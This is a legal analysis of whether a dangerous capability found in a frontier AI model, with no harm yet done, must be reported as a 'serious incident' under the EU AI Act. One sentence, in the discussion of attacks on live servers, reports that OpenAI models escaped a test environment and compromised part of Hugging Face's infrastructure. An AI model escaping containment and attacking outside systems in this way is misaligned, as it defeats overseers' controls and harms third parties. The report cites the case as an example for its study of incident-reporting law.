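# Does a newly discovered AI capability count as a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act if it has harmed no one?

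## What must providers of the most advanced models report to the EU, and since when?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have started to apply in stages. Most of them concern finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants or the AI inside a medical device. A smaller group concerns the companies that build the large models many of those products now run on, and the models themselves.

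Since 2 August 2025, the companies behind the most advanced models have had to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act ties this term to harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But months after a model's release, someone may find that it can do something dangerous that its maker never knew about, even though it has hurt nobody. This report calls this a capability discovery. It is far from obvious whether the reporting duty covers such a discovery, partly because the Act distinguishes between a "model" and a "system", words that most people use interchangeably.

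### Models and systems

A chatbot is an AI system, meaning the whole product, including its interface, filters and any connected tools. The model is the trained component inside it, and the same model may also run in a coding assistant or a bank's customer service line.

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definitions, roughly as follows. An AI system (Article 3(1)) is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model (Article 3(63)) "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can go into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A "provider" develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under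 its own name, for money or for free.

Often one company provides both the model and the system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, covers this case (the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, keeps a copy online). When a provider builds its own model into its own system and sells the system, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply on top of those for systems. So a company that offers only a chatbot built on its own model still has the duties of a model provider.

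The distinction between models and systems makes incident reporting awkward, because the duty falls on providers of *models*, while the definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is about something going wrong with an AI *system*. Anyone applying the duty has to work out how that definition applies to models.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Only providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents, which excludes most general-purpose models. Article 3(65) describes systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on things like public health, security and fundamental rights. Article 3(64) defines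 high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" mean that a systemic risk can exist in law before anything has gone wrong, so a company can have a lot to assess and mitigate even if no one has been harmed.

activeMind.legal's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to end up in this class. Either technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the legislators added a shortcut based on computing power. The law presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), as the European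 Commission (2025) restates in its guidelines. To contest the presumption, providers have to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that these rules would cover about 5 to 15 providers. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as typical models. They also worried that the computing threshold would become outdated, since some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would cross it within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find another way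 to keep the focus on the most advanced models.

### The four duties

Article 55(1) gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties, on top of the documentation and copyright rules that bind general-purpose providers more widely. The first is in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* and the other three are in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*:

- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
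- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- (c) track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay";
- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Point (c) names the AI Office as the recipient, along with national authorities "as appropriate". It sets no deadline in days.

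Of the four points, only (c) requires a provider to report to the authorities without being asked. A dangerous ability discovered after release falls under point (b) because it is a possible systemic risk from the use of the model. The provider must therefore assess and mitigate it, but point (b) does not require the provider to tell anyone. A capability discovery triggers a report under Article 55(1) only if it is a "serious incident", or at least relevant information about one.

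Companies may hesitate to hand over details of a weakness. But under Article 55(3) of the Act, confidentiality rules cover any information the authorities obtain this way, including trade secrets, as activeMind.legal notes.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 is short and doesn't explain in detail how companies should comply. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to supply that detail. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), 13 independent experts drew it up. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on) concerns models with systemic risk, and it includes deadlines for incident reports.

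As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which is not counted in the 21, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The total overstates the Code's practical reach because it includes much smaller developers, many of which probably have no systemic-risk model and so nothing yet to report under the Code.

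Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. If the Code does go further than the Act, its signatories may have promised incident reports that the law alone would not require.

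The duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs the Code. If Meta has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it owes the same incident reports as Google. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for proving compliance, so a signatory can show that it follows the Code. A company that follows neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported an expectation that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

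It seems to follow that a signatory who ignores a measure in the Code has not automatically broken the Act, but it has lost its easiest proof of compliance and needs another. Any account of what a company "must" report should therefore distinguish the Act from the Code.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It adds that the Commission will still base its enforcement on its own interpretation. That interpretation is probably the one that matters for a company deciding this month whether to file a report.

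### Dates and fines

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mondaq, 2026). One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not published the names of the companies that received the second set, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

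These requests are the AI Office's mildest tool. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission can also fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, which will include most frontier companies. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told the same outlet that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until its operator can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

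The AI Office can also learn from others that a provider has failed to report an incident. Help Net Security describes an anonymous channel for people who work with or for a provider, and a separate one for companies that build products on someone else's model. The second explicitly covers failures to report incidents. Any individual can use the general complaints tool, but it excludes complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. None of the three clearly covers outside researchers who find a dangerous capability and suspect that the provider knows about it but hasn't reported it.

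### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law numbered Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. Its best-known effect is a delay. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states being late in setting up the bodies that would apply the rules.

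The delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems, which have a separate reporting rule. *Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires their providers to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, normally within 15 days. "Serious incident" has the same definition there as in Article 55.

The Omnibus did not formally postpone Article 73, which still applies from 2 August 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the main requirements for such systems, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. In practice, the article has little effect yet, because until the classification rules apply, it is hard to see which systems count as high-risk and so which providers would have to report. The natural inference, though the Omnibus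 does not spell this out, is that the duty takes practical effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, its reports will instead go to the AI Office, with a few exceptions.

These changes do not affect model providers' duty to report incidents. In Article 3, the legislators only revised the definition of "safety component" and added two categories of company size. They left Article 3(49) and Article 55 unchanged. Incident reports can wait until 2027 only if the model dates from before August 2025.

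### An example

Suppose a company that has signed the Code releases a new model with systemic risk on 2 March 2026. Before the release, it gives the AI Office a Model Report, in which it describes what the model can do and argues that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code generally requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, so the company delivers one on 2 September.

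Five days later, on 7 September, outside researchers contact the company. They have given the model tools that the company never tested it with, and it can now find and exploit previously unknown flaws in common business software. The researchers ran every test in an isolated laboratory, so the model never touched anyone's live systems. The software's makers have fixed the flaws, and nobody was harmed.

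The company released the model after August 2025, so the transition period for older models does not apply. By September 2026, the Commission can investigate and fine it. The Model Report it filed less than a week before the discovery is based on tests that missed this capability, and the next routine update is not due until March 2027. Must the company report the discovery to the AI Office as a serious incident?

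## What has to happen before Article 3(49) calls something a serious incident?

Whether the company must report the discovery depends first on a definition only a few lines long. In the text of Article 3 that the European Commission keeps online, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
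- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure or of the way it is run;
- (c) the infringement of EU-law obligations that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

So something has to go wrong with an AI system, and that has to cause one of the four outcomes. The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism of this from industry, which has to base its reporting procedures on these terms.

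### The Commission's draft guidance

The nearest thing to an official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The Commission published it on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The draft was already late, since the text of Article 73 on the Commission's website set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance.

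The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version of the incident guidelines to apply from 2 August 2026. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a round-up from August 2026, lists new Commission guidelines on high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency among its key developments, but none on incidents. The delay to the high-risk rules has probably made a final version less urgent. The draft is visibly unfinished, with several lists ending in a bracketed ellipsis where more examples should go.

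A bigger limitation is that the draft concerns Article 73, the rule for high-risk systems. The European Commission says the draft is "not dealing with" the duty of model providers under Article 55(1)(c). It referred those providers to the Code and to its own guidelines on general-purpose models, and promised them a separate reporting template. The template came out on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

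For a model provider, the draft is therefore persuasive at most. It is still worth reading closely because Articles 55 and 73 share one definition, and it would be odd if "serious harm to property" meant one thing for software and another for the model inside it. Other parts of the draft fit models badly. Several rely on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) ties to the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documentation, and a general-purpose model hardly has a single intended purpose.

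### Incidents and malfunctions

The Act does not define "incident". In the draft, the European Commission concludes from other EU laws that do, such as those on medical devices and network security, that incidents generally have actual or potential negative consequences. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. It considers a system to malfunction when one of its functions doesn't work as intended, or when the system performs worse than the provider stated in its technical documentation. The Commission doesn't want a strict distinction between incidents and malfunctions, and gives one list of examples for both: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

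This definition of an incident is easy to meet. A chatbot that goes offline for ten minutes has had an incident, but nobody has to report it, because the Act contains no duty to report incidents that aren't serious. The reference to "potential" consequences can only help show that a harmless discovery is an incident. For the incident to be serious, Article 3(49) also requires harm.

The model's behaviour in the example might not even count as a malfunction, because the researchers asked it to find and exploit flaws in software, and it did. A malfunction would be easier to argue if the company had trained the model to refuse such requests and it had complied anyway. "Unexpected system behaviour" fits better, since the company had not found the ability in its own tests.

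An ability is also a lasting property of a model, which makes it hard to call an incident, since an incident happens at a particular time. The model could presumably do all this from the day of its release in March, but nobody would call the whole period since then an incident. The researchers' test run is a better candidate.

That test run probably involved an AI system as well. The researchers connected the model to tools, and the combination fits the broad definition in Article 3(1). Article 3(49) does not require the model's provider to have built the system. Lawyers can argue about whether "system" also covers a model on its own, but this matters less once somebody has put the model to use.

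### How far "indirectly" stretches

The European Commission's draft uses what lawyers call the "but for" test: an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or would probably not have occurred. The word "indirectly" in Article 3(49) covers secondary effects. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. In another, recruitment software discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those the software passed. The software counts as a cause in both cases, even though a human decision comes between it and the harm.

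The word "indirectly" matters a great deal for a model that can hack, because almost any harm it causes will pass through a person who misuses it, then the victim's computers, and perhaps then other people who depend on those computers. The definition allows for a chain of that length.

The words "directly or indirectly" in Article 3(49) widen the range of causes that count, but an incident must still lead to one of the harms the article lists. One of the Act's recitals, in the unofficial copy on Springlex, restates the definition without those words and refers to an incident or malfunctioning "leading to" death, serious damage to health and the other listed harms.

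Article 73 allows some uncertainty about whether an AI system caused a harm, but the harm must already have happened. In the European Commission's online copy of the article, the provider of a high-risk system has to report once it has established a causal link between the system and the serious incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If a patient has died and a diagnostic tool is reasonably likely to be the cause, the provider can't wait for proof. But when a tool looks unreliable and every patient is fine, there is no harm to link it to.

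The Act uses the word "risk" for harm that may still come, and Article 3(2) defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The researchers' discovery shows that the risk from the model is much greater than the company thought, which is why the duty to assess and mitigate applies. Article 3(49) doesn't mention probability. This is in slight tension with one of the European Commission's stated purposes for incident reporting, an "early warning system" for important risks, although a warning after the first injury can still come before others are hurt.

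Under the Commission's draft, the harm would also have to result from using the system for its intended purpose or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Harm would not count if it resulted from users' unexpected errors or from their wrong and unexpected use of the system.

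Misuse of an ability may be foreseeable even if the provider doesn't know its model has that ability. The provider may only have to foresee the general kind of misuse, and criminals can be expected to try hacking with a capable model. Once the researchers contact the company in the example on 7 September, it knows what people could do with its model and would struggle to call a later attack unforeseeable. So even if the discovery is not itself a serious incident, it makes a later attack more likely to count as one.

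In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system, one failure and one cause. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and drove up prices without explicit coordination, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and market prices collapsed by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. A "but for" test works badly in such cases, because each company can say that the same thing would have happened without its software. They want the Commission to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems. That change would be sensible and could matter for models that run as many agents at once. It would not make harmless discoveries count as serious incidents, though, because it concerns outcomes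 that several systems cause together.

### Health, infrastructure, property and the environment

The European Commission's draft borrows from EU guidance on medical devices to define serious harm to health. The definition covers life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, and any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. It also covers chronic disease, psychological disease serious enough to interfere with daily functioning, foetal distress, foetal death and birth defects.

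More surprisingly, the Commission includes medical or surgical intervention to *prevent* a life-threatening condition or an impairment. If an AI system's error causes an emergency and surgeons prevent such an outcome, the event can still qualify. This is probably the closest the draft comes to covering a near miss, and it still requires that someone needed treatment.

Critical infrastructure is anything necessary for providing an essential service, from a whole network to part of a piece of equipment. The disruption has to be both serious and irreversible. The Commission interprets "serious" fairly broadly in its draft, including the destruction of key infrastructure, disruption of social and economic activities, and a disruption that "might result in" an imminent threat to life. The word "might" applies to the consequences, so there still has to be a disruption.

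The "irreversible" requirement is much harder to meet. The Commission's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contamination of water, soil or air, and a power substation or rail junction that would take years to replace. They also include the loss of essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably reconstruct. On this reading, a cyberattack that blacks out a city for a day is serious but reversible, so it would have to qualify some other way, for instance because someone died. If the provider of a high-risk system still can't tell whether the disruption is irreversible by the two-day deadline under Article 73, the Commission wants an initial report anyway.

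The draft also compares the AI Act with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Under NIS2, companies in important sectors must notify the authorities of an incident that has caused severe operational disruption or "is capable of causing" it. The European Commission quotes that rule, but says these notifications indicate a serious incident under the AI Act only when the incident did cause severe disruption and the disruption is irreversible. It leaves out incidents that were only capable of causing severe disruption.

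Under the draft, harm to property is serious if the damage leaves it unfit for its intended purpose. The cost isn't decisive, though the Commission adds, a little confusingly, that it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission would also consider whether the owner can restore the property, its cultural or historical significance, the effect on people's livelihoods and any knock-on damage. The drafters seem to have had machines and buildings in mind. They don't address whether data and software count as property, although an AI-assisted hacker would mostly damage these.

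For environmental harm, the Commission relies on two existing directives. The relevant factors are damage to protected species and habitats, water, land and air, and the extent, duration and reversibility of that damage. A model that can hack might cause such damage by breaking into a chemical plant's systems, for example, but the damage would still have to occur before it counted as a serious incident.

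### Fundamental rights

The fundamental-rights item is met when an AI system leads to a breach of an EU law obligation meant to protect fundamental rights, even if nobody is injured or loses property. The European Commission takes these rights to mean those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Unlike the other three items, this one doesn't include the word "serious". On the wording alone, it is the lowest of the four thresholds, and a single act of unlawful discrimination by a bank's credit software could meet it.

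In the draft, the Commission reads the item narrowly, so that providers would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or whose names come from a certain region. The draft also lists a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of a different "ethical background" (presumably a slip for "ethnic"), and a risk scoring tool that infers genetic predispositions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums without their consent.

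The Commission's main argument for the narrow reading is that Article 73 only covers *serious* incidents. It adds that authorities would otherwise receive reports about incidents that need no action from them. The practical worry is fair, but the argument from the text is weaker. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", and the legislators left the word "serious" out of this item. The draft is also not quite consistent, because one of its examples of indirect causation is hardly large-scale. In that example, a credit scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable, so the person doesn't get a loan.

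A court might well accept the Commission's reading, if only because the alternative would produce very many reports. But the Commission wrote it for providers of high-risk systems and has not finalised it. A model provider therefore takes a risk if it relies on the draft's requirement of a large infringement and doesn't report a small one.

Even the lowest threshold requires an actual infringement. If a model *could* get into a clinic's patient records, nobody has yet broken data protection law. Article 3(49) also requires the incident to lead to the infringement. Someone could argue that a company which missed a dangerous ability must have evaluated its model badly and so breached Article 55, whose duties exist partly to protect fundamental rights. Even if that is right, the company would have committed the breach months before the researchers' test revealed it, so the discovery would not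 have led to the infringement.

Article 73 also has a special deadline for "widespread infringements", which Article 3(61) defines to include acts that are merely "likely to harm" the collective interests of people in several member states. Likely harm isn't enough by itself, however, because under the European Commission's draft a widespread infringement has to be reported under Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident. Article 55 doesn't mention widespread infringements.

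### The example and three variants

The table applies the definition to the researchers' discovery and to three ways in which events could have gone differently.

| What happens | Incident or malfunctioning of an AI system? | Does it lead to a listed harm? | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers test the model in an isolated laboratory | Probably | No | No |
| (a) Their test exposes real people's personal data | Probably | Yes, if the exposure breaches data protection law | Probably on the Act's wording; under the draft, only on a large scale |
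| (b) Someone uses the ability on a company's live server, which the company restores the same day | Probably | Probably not, unless the attacker also got personal data | Probably not |
| (c) Someone uses it on a hospital, and a patient suffers serious harm | Probably | Yes, serious harm to health | Yes, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable |

In the original example, nobody died or fell ill, no infrastructure stopped working, and the researchers attacked only their own laboratory set-up. The closest thing to a harm is the money the software's makers spent fixing the flaws, which they would not have spent that month without the discovery. But their software still works as intended and is now safer, so the expense falls well short of serious harm to property.

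For variant (a), suppose the researchers' copy of the software contained real customer records and the model posted them where outsiders could read them. Fundamental-rights obligations apply even if the people concerned never notice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exists to protect a Charter right, and in the draft the European Commission expects AI incident reports to overlap sometimes with the GDPR's rules for reporting data breaches.

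A leak doesn't automatically prove that someone broke the law, so one would have to identify which obligation was breached and by whom. If the only infringement was that the researchers had no right to use the records, they committed it before the model did anything, so the model didn't cause it. If the infringement was the disclosure to outsiders, the model did cause it, and the event meets the wording of the definition. The number of people affected then matters only for the large-scale requirement in the draft, which a leak of four million records would probably meet but a leak of forty probably wouldn't. The dangerous ability itself wouldn't make the event reportable in either case, and the same question would arise if a far less capable model leaked the same records.

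Variant (b) involves a real attack on a real victim, such as an online retailer. The causal link holds if the attacker would not have got in without the model. The retailer's server is unlikely to be critical infrastructure, and the disruption was reversible, since the retailer had fixed it by the evening. The quick recovery also makes it hard to show serious harm to property, although large enough lost sales might make it arguable.

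The fundamental-rights item is again the most likely route. Restoring a server doesn't take back customer data that the attacker has already copied. Even if no personal data were involved, a lawyer could argue that the break-in breached an obligation meant to protect property, which the Charter also protects. The lawyer would have to find such an obligation in EU law, and under the draft a single server would not count as large-scale. Still, the definition is hardest to apply to attacks on live servers. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider one real case reportable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

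In variant (c), the attacker shuts down a hospital's computers, doctors have to postpone an operation, and a patient's condition becomes life-threatening. That is serious harm to health, and it would count under the draft even if emergency surgery then saved the patient from lasting damage. The word "indirectly" covers the whole chain from the model to the attacker, the computers, the delay and the patient. If the attack also destroyed patient records that the hospital can't reconstruct, the infrastructure item might apply too.

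The company's best remaining defence would be that the attack was unexpected misuse, which the Commission would exclude for high-risk systems. That defence might have been plausible in the summer, but it is very weak after 7 September, because the researchers had described this kind of attack to the company. The company would have to report the patient's harm, and the researchers' message would presumably be part of the "relevant information" about a serious incident that Article 55(1)(c) requires it to pass on.

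## Can the definition be read to cover harm that might have happened?

Read plainly, Article 3(49) covers only harm that has already happened. The only wording that leaves room for a broader reading is "leads to", which can also describe a tendency, as in "smoking leads to cancer". On that reading, a dangerous flaw in an AI system could count before it had hurt anyone. The reading is strained, because an incident is a single event and the German version of the Act, which has the same legal force as the English one, refers to an incident that "has" one of the listed consequences. A case for counting the researchers' discovery would therefore need support from the rest of the Act, its purpose or its history.

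### A definition written for systems

Model providers have to apply a definition of incidents involving AI systems. The legal scholar Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, finds a contradiction in this. Since providers have to adapt the definition a little anyway, perhaps they can adapt it enough to suit models, whose most worrying failures may begin with an ability that nobody knew about.

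The legislators adapted the definition to models in recital 115. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the recital applies when, despite the provider's efforts to identify and prevent risks, "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The provider should then keep track of the incident and report to the Commission and national authorities. The recital refers to the development or use of a model where the definition refers to an AI system. This is slightly wider than the definition, because harm that a model causes during training or testing could count even if nobody has yet built the model into a product.

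The recital leaves the requirement of harm unchanged. The model's development or use must still *cause* a serious incident, which the recital distinguishes from the risks the provider was trying to prevent. In the example, the company overlooked a risk that has so far caused no harm.

Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to read a provision in a way that is clearly contrary to its wording. Recital 115 can therefore confirm that the definition covers models, but it could hardly remove the harm requirement, even if the legislators had wanted it to.

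The mismatch therefore justifies changing only the term "AI system", so that it covers a model that somebody is developing or using. Article 55(1)(c) then works without any change to "leads to".

### Foreseeable effects

A better argument starts from systemic risk, which includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. Recital 110 gives examples such as major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and offensive cyber capabilities. The last of these includes the ability to discover and exploit vulnerabilities, which the researchers found in the example. It seems odd that legislators would cite such an ability as a reason to regulate these models but not want to be told when one is discovered. Karathanasis notes the same tension between the recital, which includes foreseeable effects, and the definition of a serious incident, which leaves them out.

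However, points (a) and (b) of Article 55(1) cover foreseeable effects, through the duties to test models and to deal with "possible systemic risks". Point (c) is about "serious incidents", a term the legislators defined differently. If they had wanted reports about possible systemic risks, they could have repeated that phrase.

The rules for high-risk systems make the same distinction more clearly. Under Article 20, a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities. Article 73 separately requires providers to report serious incidents. Article 26(5) also separates risks from serious incidents for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. They must report when they have reason to think that a system may present a risk, and "also" when they have identified a serious incident. If "serious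 incident" already covered risks, much of this would be redundant. The Omnibus has delayed Articles 20 and 26, but they still show how the legislators used the terms. The chapter on general-purpose models contains a duty to report serious incidents but no counterpart to the duty in Article 20.

Reading the definition in light of systemic risk could also narrow it. Karathanasis points out that recital 110 uses plurals, such as "major accidents", while one person's death is enough under Article 3(49). To align the two, someone could argue that model providers should report only large-scale disasters. That would be a bad reading, since Article 55 uses the defined term without any such limit, but the text supports it about as much as it supports the wider reading.

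The argument from foreseeable effects gives a good reason to want reports of dangerous capabilities. As an interpretation of point (c), it is weak.

### Tracking and reporting

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents. Providers can't keep track of incidents without watching for signs of them, and a model's new ability to break into business software is a sign that an attack may follow. The phrase "relevant information" is loose and might cover such signs. If providers have to track them, perhaps they have to report them too.

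But "keep track of", "document" and "report" all have the same object, "relevant information about serious incidents", so a provider only has to track what it would also have to report. In recital 115, the provider keeps track of "the incident", meaning one that the model has already caused. The word "possible" describes corrective measures in point (c) and risks in point (b), not incidents.

"Keep track of" could be read more widely than "report". A court might accept that a provider must monitor internally for warning signs, because otherwise it would miss real incidents. But then a duty to track something would no longer imply a duty to report it. Article 33 of the GDPR separates the two in this way. A company has to document every personal data breach, but it doesn't have to notify the authority of a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. So the argument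 fails either way, because if the verbs have the same scope, none of them covers a harmless discovery, and if they don't, the company may only have to keep a record of it.

Keeping that record is still wise, because the AI Office will want to see it if an attacker later uses the capability to harm someone.

### Purpose and its limits

In *Merck v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (1983), the Court of Justice held that a court interpreting EU law must consider a provision's context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to, as well as its wording. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, lists early warning first among the purposes of incident reporting. If the definition is read in light of that purpose, a company that knows its model can break into hospital computers should tell the regulator before anyone tries it.

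The most encouraging precedent for a broad reading is probably *Sturgeon*, a 2009 case about air passengers in which the Court added to the text of an EU regulation. The regulation gave passengers fixed compensation for cancelled flights, but its articles contained no such right for delayed ones. The Court held that passengers who arrive at least three hours late can claim the same compensation because they lose time in much the same way. The airlines objected, but the Court confirmed its position in *Nelson* in 2012.

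The Court's reasoning in *Sturgeon* would be hard to apply here. The Court relied partly on a recital that mentioned long delays in connection with compensation, whereas recital 115 of the AI Act requires that the model has caused an incident. The Court also relied on equal treatment, because a passenger on a very late flight is in nearly the same position as one whose flight was cancelled. It is much harder to argue that a company whose model has hurt nobody is in the same position as one whose model has contributed to a death.

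The Court has been stricter where the wording is clear and money is at stake. *Commission v United Kingdom* (2010) concerned a VAT directive that let businesses based outside the EU reclaim tax on a list of transactions, which didn't include certain insurance and financial transactions. The Commission argued that the legislators had left these out by mistake, but the Court refused to correct the text. It stressed that people must be able to know their obligations precisely, especially under rules with financial consequences.

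The law must be even clearer before a provider can be fined. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court held that even a non-criminal penalty requires "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, it accepted that courts may gradually clarify a rule, but not that they may punish a company under a new interpretation it could not reasonably have foreseen. A provider that had read the definition, recital 115 and the Commission's draft guidance would have had little reason to expect a fine for not reporting a capability that had harmed no one.

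The law's purpose will still matter where the definition is open to interpretation. A court could use the aim of early warning to accept a long causal chain as "indirect", or to treat a model connected to a few tools as an AI system. Both readings would help in a case where someone had been hurt.

The aim of early warning does not clearly support reporting without harm. People constantly find ways to make models do things their makers tried to prevent, and most of these findings are of little interest to a regulator. Article 3(49) limits reports by requiring a listed harm. If a court removed that limit, it would have to invent another, such as a minimum probability of harm or a list of dangerous abilities, and judges are badly placed to do that. The argument from purpose is the most likely of the arguments for a wider reading to tempt a court, but it probably fails too.

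### The words that the Council removed

The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), would have made most of these arguments unnecessary. Article 3(44) defined a serious incident as any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed harm. That wording covered near misses as well as harm that had not yet happened but might.

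The Council of the EU (2022), which represents the member states' governments, removed potential harm from the definition. Its version covered "any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms, which is almost exactly the introductory wording of the current Article 3(49). The European Parliament's amendment 199 added malfunctions to the definition but kept potential harm, with the words "might have led or might lead".

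The three institutions then had to agree on one text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. For the meeting of 6 December 2023, the Council of the EU (2023) prepared a table showing the rival versions and a draft agreement side by side. For this definition, the draft agreement follows the Council's version, and a note gives "Council Mandate" as the origin of the text. The phrase "might have led or might lead" is struck through in both, but in copies of the table that have lost this formatting, it appears to be part of the text.

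| Stage | Date | Link between the incident and the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | "leads, might have led or might lead" |
| Council position | 6 December 2022 | "leads" |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | "leads, might have led or might lead" |
| Draft agreement | December 2023 | "leads" |
| AI Act | 13 June 2024 | "leads" |

So the Commission did propose to cover potential harm, Parliament wanted to keep it, and the final Act doesn't include it.

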